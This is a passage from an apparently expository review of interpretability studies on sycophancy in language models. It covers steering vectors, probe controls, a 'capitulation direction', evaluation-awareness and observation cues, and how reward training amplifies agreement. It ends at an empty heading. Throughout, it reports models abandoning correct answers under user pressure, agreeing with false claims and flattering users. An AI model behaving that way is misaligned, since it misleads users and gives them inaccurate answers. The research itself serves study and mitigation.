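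The cold control isn't ideal either, since cold replies are more direct and concise, which may help accuracy. Training the larger models on the original replies would show more clearly how much of the loss of accuracy comes from warmth.

Even if warmth does cause the errors, approval could have contributed earlier, when developers trained the original models to behave as assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, or that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation. If raters taught the models to agree when being warm, warmth training might just trigger that habit more often.

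### Playing a character who doubts

A model's role may matter as much as its mood. Kelkar and colleagues tested this with their vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. They used questions from a survey of philosophers and measured how much the model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion:

preference = log p(user's answer) − log p(other answer)

In Gemma 2 27B, the average preference for the user's answer was 1.01, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The Skeptic vector lowered this preference by 0.71, to odds of about 1.3 to 1, and a vector built to represent sycophancy lowered it by 0.88. The vectors for the three doubting roles averaged 68% of the sycophancy vector's reduction in Gemma and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

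The roles lowered Qwen's preference by 1.93 on average, but this overstates the effect specific to them, because random vectors of the same strength lowered it by 0.76, about two-fifths as much. The Judge vector also reduced the share of Qwen's answers that agreed with the user by only 4.4 points, compared with 18.1 for Skeptic.

If a model agrees because of the role it plays, accommodating roles should increase agreement. In Gemma, vectors for Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator raised the preference for agreeing by only 0.03 on average. Qwen is a poor test of this because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time. Kelkar and colleagues reduced agreement in Gemma by steering toward two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, but in Qwen they reduced it by steering away from those roles. A role's name therefore doesn't reliably predict how its vector affects agreement.

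*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) provides better evidence about accommodating characters by comparing sycophancy across personas that differ in agreeableness, the trait of being kind and cooperative. More agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of 13 models, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The relationship reversed in GPT-OSS-20B, with a correlation of −0.48. But agreeable people often care about being liked, so these personas may differ in approval-seeking as well as in warmth.

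Less agreement isn't always an improvement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a vector meant to reduce sycophancy also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. Kelkar and colleagues' main test uses philosophical questions, most of which have no settled answer, so it can't show whether their vectors make a model more truthful or only more contrary. They therefore also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. It responded correctly to all 16 with the Skeptic or Judge vector, but it had also done so without steering, so the vectors did no harm here and there were no errors for them to correct.

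The results for doubting roles are also compatible with an approval representation. Part of being a sceptic is not minding whether people like what you say, so the Skeptic vector might work by weakening an internal signal that approval matters. Kelkar and colleagues compared their role vectors with a vector for sycophancy, but not with one for approval. A simple check would be to steer toward Skeptic and measure the activations along Das's approval direction.

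### What is left for approval to explain

Das's experiment is about wanting approval. A model could also represent what a particular user would like to hear, and use this to choose its answer, without representing any wish of its own. Das's vectors would probably miss this information about the user, because the stories describe the feelings of the person seeking approval.

Some evidence suggests that models represent such information and use it. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how far a user was seeking validation, emotional support, information and so on. They trained probes to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models. Steering along the probes for validation and emotional support made the models more reassuring when users asked for personal advice, and steering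 in the opposite direction made them less so. Steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy also worked, but it damaged the quality of the replies much more.

Cheng and colleagues think that models learn these assumptions from conversations between people. They showed participants messages written to invite reassurance. Participants expected reassurance or emotional support 94% of the time when the recipient was another person, but only 58% of the time when it was an AI. A model trained on human writing may therefore offer comfort to users who wanted information.

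*Social Priors* (2026) also links a model's assumptions about users to how much it reassures them. It compares a model with four versions that had different expectations of AI users. In four of the five, including the original, the model gave more validation when it stated that the user wanted validation, though the correlations were at most 0.35. In the version that expected antisocial users, the correlation disappeared, and validation depended instead on the model's assessment of whether the user was right.

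A model that gives people the reassurance they seem to want could be seeking approval or being kind. Testing it with a user who says they enjoy being contradicted would help to tell which. A model that seeks approval should disagree with this user more, while a model that agrees only out of warmth should keep agreeing.

This account works better for personal advice than for facts. Steering the same assumptions had only weak and inconsistent effects when users suggested wrong answers to trivia questions, so an assumption that the user wanted validation probably isn't the main reason the chatbot changed its answer about the dinosaurs. Warmth fits its apology and its praise for the user better, but the experiments on warmth don't show that a model that gives in like this relies on the directions researchers used to steer it.

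## Whether a signal that can be read is one the model uses

The rival accounts all rely on patterns that researchers have read from a model's activations or added to them. The studies of expertise reached conflicting conclusions with these methods, and Das's approval vectors lost their effect after a single projection. To weigh such results, we need to know how much a successful probe or steering vector proves.

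### Probes that learn the wrong thing

In one experiment on social pressure, a probe was trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish prompts that pressed the model to accept contested health claims, for example about raw milk, from neutral text in the style of Wikipedia. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 1, long before the model's answer showed any sign of changing. It had learned to tell personal anecdotes from encyclopedic prose. Testing it on health claims left out of its training didn't reveal this problem, presumably because the two kinds of prompt differed in style in the same way for every claim.

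In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) measured a similar mistake in a probe for evaluation awareness. Devbunova trained the probe on exam-style test questions and ordinary chatbot requests of matched length, then had a model rewrite ordinary requests in an exam format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. When the training data included tests and ordinary requests in both formats, the error rate was only 7.2%. This probe may still have learned to recognise a text's source, since all the ordinary requests came from one collection.

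*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with a simple argument that accuracy alone can't reveal this kind of problem. Suppose one probe gives a restaurant review 1 point if the service was good and 0 if it was bad. Another does the same but adds half a point if the food was good. On the second probe, reviews of bad service score at most 0.5 and reviews of good service score at least 1, so both probes separate good from bad service perfectly. Klein then trained real probes on reviews in which opinions of food and service usually matched. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the scores of the most accurate service probes 54–83% of the way from one service rating to the other.

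A probe's direction also depends on the wording of its training prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built evaluation-awareness directions by giving identical tasks different introductions. Directions built with the same introductions but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built with different introductions averaged 0.37. Larger models appeared more aware of being tested with some introductions and less aware with others.

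Four controls help to catch such problems:

- Matching the length and writing style of the two groups of prompts stops a probe from relying on them.
- Shuffling the labels and repeating the procedure shows how well the method scores when there is nothing to find.
- Testing on new questions and topics shows whether the probe has only memorised its examples.
- Adding random vectors of equal size shows how much of a steering effect comes from disturbing the model.

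### The search for a capitulation direction

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) applied several of these controls to the kind of retreat the chatbot made over the dinosaurs. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected to the answers by expressing doubt, claiming to be an expert, sounding upset, or saying that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%.

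The researchers recorded the activation just before the model's second answer, using questions on which the model had given in to some objections and resisted others. For each question, they took the difference between the average activation when the model gave in and the average when it resisted. They then averaged these differences across questions to get a direction. Comparing answers to the same question keeps the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones.

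They scored the direction with AUROC, the probability that a case where the model gave in lies further along the direction than a case where it held firm. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In a pilot with 52 cases, Qwen's direction scored 0.81. But each activation contained 1,536 numbers, and with so many numbers and so few cases, a direction can separate almost any two groups. The researchers therefore required more:

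1. They left out one question at a time, built the direction from the others, and scored it on the question they had left out.
2. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times. The real direction had to beat the average shuffled score by at least two standard deviations.
3. They ran the same procedure on something the activations certainly contain, namely whether the user had objected at all.
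4. They required an AUROC of at least 0.70, a threshold they had fixed in advance.

The pilot's score fell to 0.53 on questions the direction had not seen. With the full data, the AUROC scores were:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions used to build the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Questions left out | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Score needed to beat shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
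| Whether the user had objected | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's direction scored barely higher than the shuffled labels, Llama's scored no higher, and both were far below 0.70. The perfect scores in the last row show that the procedure can find a strong direction when one exists. The models might still represent capitulation in a more complicated pattern, or in individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

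The null result and the 99.6% accuracy that Genadi and colleagues reported for Gemma-3-4B can both be correct, because the two teams used different examples and read the activations at different positions.

### A direction that appears in larger models

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, then repeated the search in eight models, with more questions and five wordings of each kind of objection. None of the five models below 7 billion parameters reached 0.70, but all three larger ones did. The researchers projected the direction out of every layer in two of these, and in one small model whose direction had failed:

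| Model | AUROC | Gave in before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the retreats. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses something along that direction, though most of its retreats must have other causes. Aamir and Bin Adil also conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether the model uses the signal the probe detects. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for the smallest model includes a drop as large as Qwen2.5-7B's. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would be a better control than removing a failed direction from another model.

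Another weakness of the design is that each model received each kind of objection only once per question, so every comparison between giving in and holding firm also compared two kinds of objection. The direction may therefore partly reflect the objections' wording. The researchers checked this by building separate directions within each kind of objection. These all had positive cosines with one another, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

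Some of the behavioural findings held in the larger study. In the first study, Qwen gave in more often to plain doubt than to an upset user, while Llama did the opposite. When the wording was varied, each pattern still held, for Qwen at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and for Llama at 8 billion, but the effect disappeared in the original 1-billion-parameter Llama. Llama models also remained more likely than Qwen models to withdraw an answer without giving another.

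The first study's claim that objections do more harm than good held only for small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 31.9% of its correct answers and corrected 33.3% of its wrong ones, while the largest Qwen model gave up 15.1% and corrected 22.9%.

### Agreeing with opinions and agreeing with facts

A vector that reduces agreement might reduce sycophancy, or it might make the model answer "no" more often. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan separated these possibilities by presenting both sides of 25 topics in different conversations. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs may prefer cats, but if it also agrees that dogs are better than cats, it is probably agreeing with whatever the user says.

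Llama-3-8B was prompted to talk like a friend and begin with yes or no. The model usually agreed with both sides on seven topics, most of them matters of taste such as tea versus coffee. On well-established facts, it generally agreed with the true statement and rejected the false one.

Buchan built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. Steering with it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%, and agreement with true statements by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. The two reductions differed by 75 points, compared with 7 points for a random vector.

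Factual agreement fell because the vector contrasts all agreement with all disagreement, whatever the reason. At layer 8, the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both sets of directions. This similar overlap can't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further. Perhaps the model had little reason to prefer either answer about tea and coffee, so a little steering was enough to change its answer. Buchan suggests that the difference arises later, as the model writes its answer, or in individual attention heads.

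The two sets of activations may also differ because the sycophantic topics were mostly about taste and the factual ones mostly about science, rather than because the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. Buchan compared the split with random splits of the same activations, but these mix the subjects together, so they don't rule out this explanation. A more useful comparison would be between two sycophantic topics, such as pets and drinks. If their activations differed just as much, the original difference would be weak evidence that the model represents sycophancy.

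The friendly role also mattered a great deal. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements on the sycophantic topics, which supports the view that role drives some agreement. The role also changed the side effects of steering. At a lower strength, the same vector reduced agreement with true statements by only 3% when the model was playing a friend, but by 30% under the neutral prompt.

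### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

The best probe for a concept may not be the best steering vector, because a probe can cancel irrelevant variation by giving weight to numbers the concept doesn't affect. Suppose that a concept raises the first of two numbers by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the difference between the averages with and without the concept is (1, 0). Both numbers also vary for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best probe is then (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second number cancels much of the unrelated variation in the first. If the variation is normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for (1, 0). But steering along it would also lower the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

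Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ records how the numbers vary together within each group, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, λ = 0 gives the direction (1, −0.9), and a very large λ gives (1, 0).

Directions for truthfulness and sentiment were compared in three models, at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For both concepts in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was. Steering with the best truthfulness probes changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering with that difference. The best sentiment probes steered about as well as the difference did, so the gap depends on the concept.

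Probes can also draw on information that plays little part in the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to divide a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into separate features. When features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer were removed, up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers changed. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

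### What a steering effect can show

A steering effect clearly larger than that of random vectors shows that the direction affects the model's output, but not what the direction represents. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that labelled every inference valid, even contradictions. A steering vector appeared to fix this, raising accuracy on contradictions to 100%. But when they added the same vector on valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had mostly pushed the model toward the word "contradiction".

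*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes another effect that was far larger than that of random vectors but vanished when the researchers reversed the answer labels. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several quite different vectors can produce the same behaviour. So even a vector that reliably changes deference needn't be the model's own representation of authority.

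A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 datasets and found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences behind the vector pointed in similar directions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but can't be steered with a difference of average activations. The failure of the average physician vector is therefore only weak evidence against a general signal of trust.

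### A checklist for claims about authority

A claim that a model represents authority, in the sense of standing, should pass these checks:

- **Style:** a probe can tell experts from novices when both write at the same length and in the same style.
- **New cases:** it works on topics and job titles it has not seen, and clearly beats shuffled labels.
- **Wording:** different ways of introducing the expert give similar directions.
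- **Specificity:** the probe's score changes with expertise, but not when only the speaker's confidence, right to give instructions, or chosen answer changes.
- **Use:** removing the direction in realistic conversations reduces the difference between how the model treats experts and novices, and does so more than removing random directions.
- **Side effects:** the model still accepts true statements and doesn't simply favour "no" or a particular answer letter.

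## Whether approval, authority and agreement are one representation or several

A direction for authority could pass every check on this list without showing how general it is. A model might have a single abstract representation of answering to someone, which is active whenever an expert speaks, a user hopes for praise or a grader assigns a score. Or it might have a separate representation for each situation, all of which make it more agreeable. Removing a single shared representation should reduce deference to experts, flattery and attempts to please graders all at once, while removing one of several may not affect the other behaviors.

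### Double dissociation and transfer tests

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether two mental abilities are separate. If a patient with brain damage can recognise faces but can no longer read, reading might simply be harder, and so be affected first by any damage. But if a second patient can read but can't recognise faces, difficulty can't explain both cases. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

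In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) apply the same standard to language models. To show that two behaviours are separate, researchers must change each one without changing the other.

To test whether approval, authority and agreement share one representation, researchers train a probe or build a steering vector on one kind of case and try it on another, in both directions. If a probe for deference to professors also detected deference to graders, the model might represent something the two have in common. The usual probe controls are still needed, because a probe can also transfer when both kinds of case merely share a phrase.

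### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. A model shows sycophantic agreement when it repeats a user's false claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine agreement when the user says 6 and it repeats that. Sycophantic praise is effusive praise of the user, such as calling a mathematics professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is, whether or not the answer is right.

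The researchers used simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements. They kept only questions the model could reliably answer when no user had given an opinion. Among other criteria, the model had to be right in at least 80% of 50 attempts. For each behaviour, they computed a direction as the difference between average activations recorded at the end of each response.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 35. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern.

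Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models. They divided the change in the target behaviour by the largest change in either of the other two, and averaged this ratio over layers:

| Steering along | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

In every case, the target behaviour changed several times more than the others. In Qwen3-30B, these effects first appeared around layer 20, where the two agreement directions were becoming less similar.

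The effects were much smaller on more natural questions from TruthfulQA. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of its responses, and steering changed this by between −4.5 and +2.9 percentage points. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points, which gives a ratio of about 26. But genuine agreement made up only about 6% of responses, so it had less room to change. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, a much smaller difference.

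### Two simpler signals could explain the split

These results are good evidence against a single switch for agreement, but they don't show that a model has a dedicated representation of sycophantic agreement. It might have one signal for whether an answer matches the user's and another for whether the answer is correct. Writing 1 for yes and −1 for no, the four possible responses are:

- sycophantic agreement: (1, −1)
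- genuine agreement: (1, 1)
- correct disagreement: (−1, 1)
- incorrect disagreement: (−1, −1)

Subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

sycophantic agreement = (4/3, −4/3)

genuine agreement = (4/3, 4/3)

The cosine between these directions is 0. If the model has only the first signal, both directions become (4/3, 0) and the cosine is 1. So the fall from 0.99 to 0.07 is what we would expect if the model first represents whether the answers match and only later whether the answer is correct.

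The two signals could also explain the selective steering. Steering along (1, −1) pushes the model toward the user's answer and toward a wrong answer. These pushes add up when the user is wrong but cancel when the user is right, which leaves genuine agreement unchanged. When the model is steered away from genuine agreement, the pushes add up if the user is right and cancel if the user is wrong. A model could therefore pass the test for double dissociation without representing sycophancy itself. To check this, researchers could add the sycophantic vector when no user has suggested an answer. If the model starts making mistakes, the vector isn't specific to pleasing users.

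*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives some support to the idea that correctness is one of the ingredients. In twelve models, Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they responded to users' wrong and right opinions, and again by how differently they responded to false and true statements. Typically, about two-thirds of the top heads appeared in both rankings, and the directions for the two distinctions had cosine similarities between 0.43 and 0.81. Agreement on matters of opinion used some of the same heads, but its direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness.

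In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan found that topics differed by degree, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues had made a sharp distinction. The more readily the model had agreed with both sides of a topic, the more steering reduced its agreement. The correlation was 0.88 across the original 25 topics, and predictions from those topics correlated at 0.84 with the results on 12 new ones. This looks more like a difference in how firmly the model holds an answer than like two distinct kinds of agreement.

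Vennemeyer and colleagues found praise to be independent of agreement partly because they added praise to right and wrong answers alike, which largely cancels agreement out of the praise direction. Their result shows that models can represent the two separately when researchers vary them separately, but not that the two are independent in ordinary conversations, where praise and agreement often occur together.

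### Approval-seeking and its neighbours

Jain and colleagues tested approval-seeking more directly. They put Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to play a warm, approval-seeking, conflict-avoiding or neutral character. From layer 14 onward, probes told the characters apart perfectly, while a classifier that saw only the model's replies was right 57.8% of the time. Each character had different instructions, so it is unsurprising that the activations differed too. When the model had no instructions and only the situation suggested a motive, probes still reached 96.7% accuracy, though the wording of the situations may have helped.

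Their interventions give little sign of a separate mechanism for approval. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the character's effect, but removing them from an approval-seeking run changed little. Of the 96 attention heads they examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for approval-seeking or avoiding conflict, but none was specific to either of those two motives, so the results fall short of a double dissociation.

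Jain and colleagues also found that the neutral character's activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding ones in about 85% of cases. They suggest that training makes models avoid conflict rather than seek approval. Another possible explanation is that the conflict-avoiding instructions changed the activations least.

*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pressure from one user and pressure from a group shift Llama-3.1-8B's activations in similar directions, toward a shared "compliance subspace". But both shifts are measured from a neutral prompt, so the shared part might represent only that somebody has stated an answer. Comparing them with a prompt that mentions the same answer without pressure would help rule this out.

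### Facts and opinions in two models

Baez and colleagues asked whether giving way on a fact and giving way on an opinion involve the same representation. In their factual conversations, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view, the assistant takes a more neutral position, and the user objects. The model under study then writes the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a person who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 88% of them.

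The researchers balanced the length of the conversations and trained probes on 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples of each type. They also built a steering vector for each type. The results for the two models were very different:

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
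| Opinion probe, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, factual vector | 68 points | 22 points |
| Change in factual sycophancy, opinion vector | 64 points | 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, opinion vector | 80 points | 59 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, factual vector | 82 points | 19 points |

The probe scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. In Gemma, a probe or vector from one type of sycophancy, opinion or factual, works nearly as well on the other. In Llama, the probes lose much of their accuracy and the vectors much of their effect when applied to the other type. Llama doesn't show a clean double dissociation, though, because the opinion vector still has half the effect of the factual vector on factual sycophancy.

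Gemma's representations of sycophancy about facts and about opinions may look like one partly because it tends to concede with phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", whatever the subject. A classifier given only the text scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. For Llama, it scored 0.88 and 0.84. Training the text classifier on one type of sycophancy and testing it on the other would show how much of the probes' transfer comes from such phrases.

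The cosines also come from one layer in each model, layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. Vennemeyer and colleagues saw a cosine fall from 0.99 to 0.07 within a single model, so other layers might give different results.

Baez and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama somewhat more by steering with separate vectors for facts and opinions than with one combined vector. The lowest rate they reached without spoiling the replies fell from 11% to 9% for factual sycophancy and from 14% to 7% for opinion sycophancy. Some improvement is likely even if the model doesn't represent the two kinds separately, because two adjustable strengths give more combinations to try than one.

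Because the results were opposite in the two models, any claim that sycophancy is represented as one thing or as several has to name the model, and probably the layer and type of prompt as well. Some structure carries over between models. Sadeghi and Becker translated truthfulness and sentiment probes from one model to another with a linear map, and the probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors lost more of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. So an intervention that works in one model may work less well in another, even when both encode similar information.

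### Why failed transfer can mislead

A model may have a general direction even when a probe trained on some kinds of cases fails on a new kind. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to match a user's, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

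Ordinary cosine similarity can also mislead, because it counts all directions equally, including those along which activations hardly vary. It explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gave more weight to higher-variance directions explained 98%. Baez and colleagues' cosines are therefore less informative than their transfer scores.

How separate the signals are also depends on training. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models before chatbot training. After it, they scored 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one.

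But a probe can work on every kind of case it was trained on without capturing an abstract concept. If a model represents one signal as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 1) detects both by adding the two coordinates, even though the signals are separate. To show that a direction is general, researchers have to test it on a kind of case they left out of training.

### How far a signal for authority carries over

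*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) comes closest to a test of this kind for authority. The study presented models with false claims about the colours of familiar things. A high-authority prompt might say that the grass is definitely purple, and a low-authority one that there is an unverified rumour that it is. Qwen2.5-7B followed the high-authority claims 90% of the time and the low-authority ones 14% of the time.

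The researchers found a direction s, of length 1, for the difference in authority, using prompts in which the claim was true. They then exchanged only the part of each activation that lies along s:

h' = h_low + (z_high − z_low)s

Here z_high and z_low are the two activations' components along s. Exchanging these values at eight layers, in both directions, closed 68% of the gap between high- and low-authority claims in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Like activation patching, this method uses values from normal prompts, so it gives better evidence than steering does that the models ordinarily use s.

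On the colour questions, directions built from confident wording, credible sources, cited evidence or consensus each made the model follow claims of the other types more often. These are all reasons to believe a claim, so the directions may share a general credibility signal, of which standing is only one part.

The signal carried over poorly to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, the colour directions closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for directions learned on those questions. On the colour questions, the material directions closed 21%, compared with 74% for the colour directions. With facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one subject detected authority almost perfectly in the other, but exchanging values along it at any single layer had almost no effect. Single-layer exchanges also had weaker effects within the colour questions, so this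 result may understate how much carries over.

### A test for accountability

Shih and colleagues varied only how believable a claim was. No published study appears to have trained separate probes for standing, sanction and being observed, then tested each probe on the other two concepts. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points to a similar gap in research on conformity, where few experiments separately vary whether an answer is public, whether someone evaluates it, and how the parties are related.

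Such an experiment could keep the question and the suggested answer fixed and change one thing at a time:

| Signal | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | A cardiologist suggested this answer | A first-year student suggested this answer |
| Sanction | The program's score will decide whether you are retrained | The program's score will have no effect |
| Being observed | A reviewer will read your reply | Your reply will be deleted unread |

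The cardiologist never sees the reply, and the reviewer has no power over the model, so each contrast is about one signal as far as possible. The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Write each contrast in many ways, with little vocabulary in common between the three. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers a starting point, with 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in whether it looks like a test. But Noël found that only 27% of the variation in such directions was common to all wordings, and that adding wordings improved comparisons between models far more than adding questions did.
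2. Train a probe on each signal and test it on all three, as well as on an irrelevant contrast, such as whether the reply will appear in blue or black. A classifier that sees only the text should fail to transfer.
3. Train a probe on two signals and test it on the third. A probe that merely adds up standing and sanction should fail to detect an observer.
4. Exchange activations along each direction, as Shih and colleagues did, and measure whether the model becomes more or less willing to contradict the suggested answer.

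Even if all these transfers failed, the model might still represent accountability as a combination. In Bovens's definition, neither an observer nor a penalty is enough alone. Researchers could look for a combined signal by calculating

c = a(both) − a(observer only) − a(sanction only) + a(neither)

where each a is an average activation. If the model merely adds the two signals together, c should be close to zero. A large c could also come from an odd interaction between two sentences, so it would have to keep the same direction when the wording changes.

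If the probes transferred and the exchanges changed behaviour across all three signals, the model would have something like a general notion of answering to someone. If the probes transferred but the exchanges did not change behaviour, the model might only represent the three situations as related, which any model trained on text about them could do. If only the combination had a stable direction, studies that look for authority, reward or observation separately would miss it.

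## How agreement displaces an answer the model knows to be correct

However a model represents its audience, some further process must lead from that representation to a wrong answer on a question the model can answer correctly. Training is part of the explanation, because it can make agreement more likely in general. The rest is the competition, during a single answer, between the pull toward the user's view and what the model has learned about the question.

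### How ratings amplify a small preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to the usual training objective, the average reward minus a price β for drifting from the earlier model. After training, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(k · r(x, y))

where π_ref is the model before this stage, r is the reward, and k = 1/β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards.

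Suppose a user states a false belief and the model initially agrees 30% of the time. If answers that agree all score 0.2 higher than answers that correct the user, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2k). At k = 5, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.43 × 2.72 ≈ 1.17, so the model agrees 54% of the time. At k = 10, the odds reach 0.43 × 7.39 ≈ 3.18, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

In the standard model of how ratings relate to rewards, an advantage of 0.2 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 55% of the time. Raters who are almost indifferent can therefore produce a chatbot that agrees with a false belief three times out of four.

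More generally, the share of agreeing answers changes by

change = Cov(A, exp(k · r)) / Z

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and Z is the average of exp(k · r). Both Z and the covariance are computed over the answers the model gave before this training. So agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(k · r) than correcting ones. When k is small, this means agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

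Training adds little agreement to a model that almost never agrees at the start. If agreeing answers start at 1% instead of 30%, the same advantage raises their share to only 2.7% at k = 5 and 6.9% at k = 10. Strong training can also have the opposite effect to weak training, because exp(k · r) gives most of the weight to the highest scores when k is large. Suppose correcting answers all score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.2, and the rest are charming enough to score 1. Agreeing answers then score lower on average, and at k = 0.5 their share falls slightly, from 30% to 29.6%. At k = 5 it rises to 87%.

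Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model, and for each one had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

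This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the model wrote the 128 answers because it was instructed to, while the condition concerns answers it would have given without that instruction. The reward also favoured correction on most prompts, so training on ratings doesn't necessarily increase sycophancy overall, although sycophancy did increase in the one pair of models the researchers compared before and after such training.

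Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person is most likely to share the mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

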